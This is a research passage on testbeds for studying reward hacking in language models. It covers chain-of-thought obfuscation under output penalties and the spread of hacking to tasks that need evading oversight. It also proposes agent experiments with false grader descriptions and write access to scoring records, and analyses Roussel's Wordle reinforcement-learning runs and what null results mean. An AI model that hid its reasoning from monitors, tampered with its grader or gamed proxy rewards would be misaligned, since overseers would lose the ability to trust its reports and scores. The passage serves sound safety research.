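Cheap experiments can reproduce a closely related effect. In the toy environments of *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT*, a model penalized for mentioning a form of cheating in its final output also stopped mentioning it in its reasoning, even though the penalty did not apply to the reasoning. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* gives two explanations. A model that learns to produce safe-looking outputs may generalize this to its reasoning. Also, because the output depends on the reasoning before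 it, training reinforces safe-looking reasoning that leads to safe-looking outputs. A design testbed could include this effect if its optimizer wrote a rationale for each design and a monitor read it.

### Misbehaviour that spreads to other tasks

Reward hacking can also change how a model behaves in other situations. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025) showed that models trained on hackable rewards became misaligned in broader ways. A smaller experiment, *supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises*, trained models to hack on tasks where hacking did only minor harm. Successful hacking on tasks where it did serious harm then rose from 28% to 78%. When models were trained only on tasks without oversight, successful hacking on tasks that required evading oversight rose from 23% to 50%. The tasks were synthetic and similarly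 structured, so some of the increase may come from familiarity with the format.

Studying this spread of misalignment to other behaviour requires a model that keeps what it learns and can also do other tasks. A search over designs, such as gradient ascent on a protein surrogate, changes the protein but not the search algorithm, so nothing learned in one search carries over to the next. A sequence model trained on an Ehrlich function keeps what it learns, but it can only write sequences, so misalignment couldn't appear in any other behaviour.

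In the fine-tuning experiment, the unwanted generalization was stronger in GPT-4.1 than in the smaller GPT-4.1-mini. A testbed that uses a small model to save money may therefore understate the effect.

### A language model as the design optimizer

These objections apply to the usual search algorithms, which an experimenter can replace. LLOME already uses a language model to propose sequences, but the model is small and never sees a description of its grader. An experimenter could use a capable agent instead, let it alter part of the measurement, and compute the true score from a protected copy. *Countdown-Code* is a precedent, since it lets a model edit the file that tests its solution.

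Running the same agent under several conditions would separate what it does with knowledge from what it does with access:

| What the agent gets | What the experimenter can test |
|---|---|
| Surrogate scores only | Whether it exploits the surrogate's errors, as an ordinary search does |
| Scores and a correct description of the grader | Whether knowledge makes it exploit those errors sooner |
| Scores and a false description of the grader | Whether it acts on its beliefs about the grader |
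| Write access to part of the scoring record | Whether it tampers with the record |

For the third condition, researchers could instruct the agent to satisfy all four motifs of an Ehrlich function but falsely state in the description that the grader counts only two. An agent that neglects the other two has followed its belief about the grader rather than its instructions. This would combine the approach of Højmark and colleagues with an exact true score.

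Such a testbed would no longer be entirely cheap. Evaluating the Ehrlich function would still take almost no compute, and a log of file changes would reveal tampering, but someone would have to read the agent's reasoning to learn what it believed. METR's investigation, with about 1,300 transcripts, used roughly $400,000 worth of computing credits. The design problem would also contribute less, because the results would depend mainly on the agent. Chess serves almost as well, since a program can check its true outcome too.

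### Seven training runs without lasting hacking

A language model given an exploitable proxy won't necessarily hack it. In *A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs*, Roussel (2026) tried seven times to produce hacking by reinforcement learning and failed each time. In Wordle, a player has six turns to guess a secret word. A green tile marks a correct letter in the right place, and a yellow tile marks a letter that belongs elsewhere in the word. Roussel used a 0.5-billion-parameter model and a list of 156 words. The true score was higher for faster solutions, while the proxy rewarded coloured tiles.

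Before training on a proxy, Roussel checked that it was plausible. It had to give a competent player at least 1.5 times the score of a random one, and its correlation with the true score had to be at least 0.30. A proxy that scored yellow tiles higher than green ones passed, with a ratio of 1.72 and a correlation of 0.67, but one that rewarded only yellow tiles failed.

The first four runs used the average tile score per turn. Several of the early runs simply produced better players, and one solved 68% of its games, compared with 57.5% before training. Roussel then calculated that exploiting these proxies was worth only about 0.03 or 0.04 points. Later runs added up the tile scores over all turns, which rewards long games. This change and the preference for yellow tiles together raised the value of the exploit to about 1.2 points. A player who dragged out the game could earn 3.2 to 3.4 points,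 while a fast solver could earn only 2.0 to 2.1.

During the sixth run, games lengthened to the maximum of six turns and then shortened to 3.75 by the end. Roussel interprets this as hacking that appeared and then disappeared. But this kind of training plays several games on one secret word before moving to the next. If each figure comes from a single word, a hard word followed by an easy one could explain much of the change. The seventh run had no KL penalty, yet it produced no hacking by Roussel's test.

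That test may have been too narrow. It required the average proxy score to rise and the true score to fall, but the last three runs had trained on the sum rather than the average. In the seventh run, the share of solved games stayed at 60.5% while the true score fell from 0.297 to 0.278, so the solved games must have taken longer. Longer games usually have higher sums, so the model may have slightly exploited the proxy it was trained on without meeting the test's criteria. The fall could also be chance, since another of Roussel's models showed a fall of 0.051 that disappeared in two replications.

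Roussel then produced hacking by training the model to imitate a scripted player that collected yellow tiles for several turns before trying to solve the game. One resulting model solved 64.5% of its games, up from 53%, while its true score fell from 0.245 to 0.207. Multiplying its average tile score by its average number of turns gives about 2.8 points per game, compared with 2.0 for the model it started from. The small model could therefore learn a hack that earned more points, but reinforcement learning either didn't find it or didn't keep it.

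### What a null result can mean

A null result is informative only if the testbed would probably have shown a real effect. Suppose there is a 50% chance that capable models tamper with a certain kind of grader, and that the testbed never gives a false alarm. If the testbed would detect real tampering 90% of the time, a null result lowers the estimate to 9%. If it would detect tampering only 10% of the time, a null result lowers the estimate only to 47%. Gradient ascent, the optimizer in a standard design testbed, can't tamper with its grader, so finding no tampering there leaves the estimate at 50%.

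The number of runs also matters. Only the last two Wordle runs offered a large reward for hacking. If hacking had a 50% chance of emerging in each, there would be a 25% chance of seeing it in neither.

Roussel's extra measurements make the null result more useful, because they rule out some explanations:

| Possible reason for no hacking | Check | Result in the Wordle testbed |
|---|---|---|
| The exploit pays too little | Calculate its value directly | True of the first four runs, not of the last two |
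| Training never samples it | Compare rewards for short and long games before training | Games of six turns already earned about twice as much as games of two |
| The model can't carry it out | Train the model on demonstrations | It could |
| The test misses it | Measure the same proxy that training used | Roussel measured the average, but the last three runs used the sum |
| Training is too short or too weak | Train for longer, with more seeds | Untested |
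| The model doesn't understand the grader | Use a more capable model and describe the grader to it | Untested |

The seven runs show at most that brief reinforcement learning of a small, already competent player didn't produce a lasting hack. They provide little evidence about the agents in the OpenAI evaluation, which were far more capable and could reason about their scorer. The chess experiment was also simple, but its models could understand the game's software, and hacking was common.

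Even a well-designed test can miss reward-seeking in capable models. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model that tries to satisfy the grader behaves exactly like one that pursues the intended goal whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. If a model stops cheating after its developers improve their graders, it may have better aims, or it may have learned that cheating no longer earns reward. Changing what the model believes about the grader while keeping its instructions the same would help distinguish these two explanations.
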